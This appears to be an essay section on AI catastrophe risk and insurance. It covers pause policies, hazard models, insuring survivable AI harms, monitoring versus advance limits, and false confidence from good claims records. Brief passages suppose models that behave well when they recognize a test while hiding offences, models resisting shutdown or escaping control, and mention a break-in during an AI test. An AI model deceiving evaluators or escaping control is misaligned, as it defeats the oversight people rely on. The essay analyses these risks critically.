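Gan divides the hazard into two kinds. State hazard comes from having a model of a given ability in use, and it accumulates every month. Step hazard comes from moving to a stronger model. A pause in development stops only the step hazard, but *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) shows that, when hazard is modeled this way, the state hazard also falls during a pause if safety research continues.

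Under Gan's main policy, a developer spends months doing only safety research while its computing power keeps growing. If the pause lasts a year, its computing power quadruples. It can then repeat its original development path with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use some of the rest for more safety research. In one version, this cuts the chance of losing control from 75% to 8%, and customers receive 13% less value over five years. The starting figures are the AI Futures Project's judgements.

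The comparison with an insurer's reserve breaks down because an insurer knows what premiums it charges, while nobody knows how much protection a month of safety research adds. In Gan's scenario, the final model without protection is 57 times as dangerous as the proposed cap allows, so research must halve the danger almost six times. This takes about 17 months if every computer is devoted to safety and each halving takes 2.9 months. Gan assumes that, because of foreign competition, a government would accept a delay of at most a year. If research were only half as productive, no plan could keep the danger under the cap within that limit. Safety knowledge may also become less useful when a new kind of model arrives, and no auditor can measure it.

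Unlike an insurer's reserve, a delay in building superintelligence offers protection only if people use the time to reduce the hazard. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world can prepare, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). But in a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that standing still is not safe if dangerous technology already exists.

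Growing wealth might also lower the hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that a richer society gives up more consumption for safety, so the hazard may rise and then fall, and faster growth would bring the safe period closer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) shows that if society does not make this trade and the hazard keeps rising with consumption, extinction is certain even when the rise is slow.

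Trammell and Aschenbrenner's optimistic result also assumes that all technology speeds up together. They give an example in which one technology accelerates while the tools that protect against it improve at a fixed pace, and the chance of survival drops to zero. AI development that moves faster than safety research looks more like that example.

### Three replies

Most harm from AI will probably fall far short of ruin. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* says most AI events could be severe without being catastrophic, though it concedes that insurance may become largely irrelevant if AI causes harm on a civilizational scale. If an agent makes unauthorized payments or a robot injures workers, the victims survive, courts can put a monetary value on the loss, and insurers can learn from it. The risk of extinction is no reason to leave those losses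 uninsured.

Forecasts suggest that most engineered pandemics would be survivable. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calculates from these forecasts that 0.2% of such pandemics would end in extinction according to superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record, and 3.9% according to specialists. Preparing for the survivable ones would cover more than 96% of cases on either estimate. The remaining cases still matter, because the specialists' figures imply an extinction risk of 0.023% a year, or about 2.3% over a century.

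Smaller disasters may also come first and give warning. Thomas notes that the American nuclear industry created its own self-regulatory body after regulation and insurance had both failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident, which people survived and could learn from. Suppose 20 small AI disasters happen for every ruinous one. The ruinous one then has about a 5% chance of coming first. If every small disaster leads to reforms that halve the chance that the next one is ruinous, the chance of ever reaching ruin is about 9%. Without reforms, it would approach 100% as the disasters continued. Learning from small disasters can therefore greatly reduce the risk, but it cannot remove the 5% chance that the ruinous one comes first.

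The warning also has to concern the same danger. Thousands of chatbot errors reveal little about whether a model would resist being shut down. A model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test might also avoid small offences that would expose it.

The third reply is that some financial tools need no failure statistics. A developer can run a reverse stress test of an event that has never happened, and a regulator can limit what a model may do without estimating how likely it is to misbehave. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues further that only limits set in advance can bound the chance of an irreversible event. A trading firm blocks oversized orders before sending them because it cannot take them back once the exchange has filled them. In the paper's simulations, adding monitors or giving them more authority did not change the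 probability of catastrophe.

The simulations were almost certain to produce this result because they fix the time of the catastrophe regardless of what the monitors do. Monitoring can help when a disaster takes time to develop. For example, OpenAI's staff could have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face by stopping the test after the first alert.

Limits also need a basis. *The Precautionary Principle* would restrict an activity, without calculating a probability, if its harm could spread worldwide and be irreversible. Applying this test, it recommended severe limits on genetically modified crops but treated the harm from nuclear energy as comparatively contained. Anyone who doubts that conclusion will want more evidence than the test requires. Bostrom, who favours acting early, warns that people could use speculative fears to justify aggression, oppressive security agencies or cuts to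 civil liberties.

### False confidence

The critics answer all three replies by saying that people may trust a tool with unsurvivable losses because it has a good record on survivable ones. UBS looked safe by the official measure shortly before its mortgage losses, and LTCM's partners returned money to investors because their own figures showed that the fund did not need it.

The same could happen with AI insurance. If one incident in 1,000 is ruinous, there is a 90% chance that none of the next 100 will be. An insurer could predict the cost of all 100 accurately, and a regulator might therefore relax limits on what the developer's models may do. The accurate predictions would not make a ruinous incident any less likely, and the looser limits could make one more likely.

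This objection is a reason not to use the insurer's results to decide how much risk of ruin to allow, though it does not justify refusing to insure small losses. An insurer that has priced a developer's claims correctly for ten years knows little about whether the next model could escape control, because perhaps none of the models it insured could have done so.
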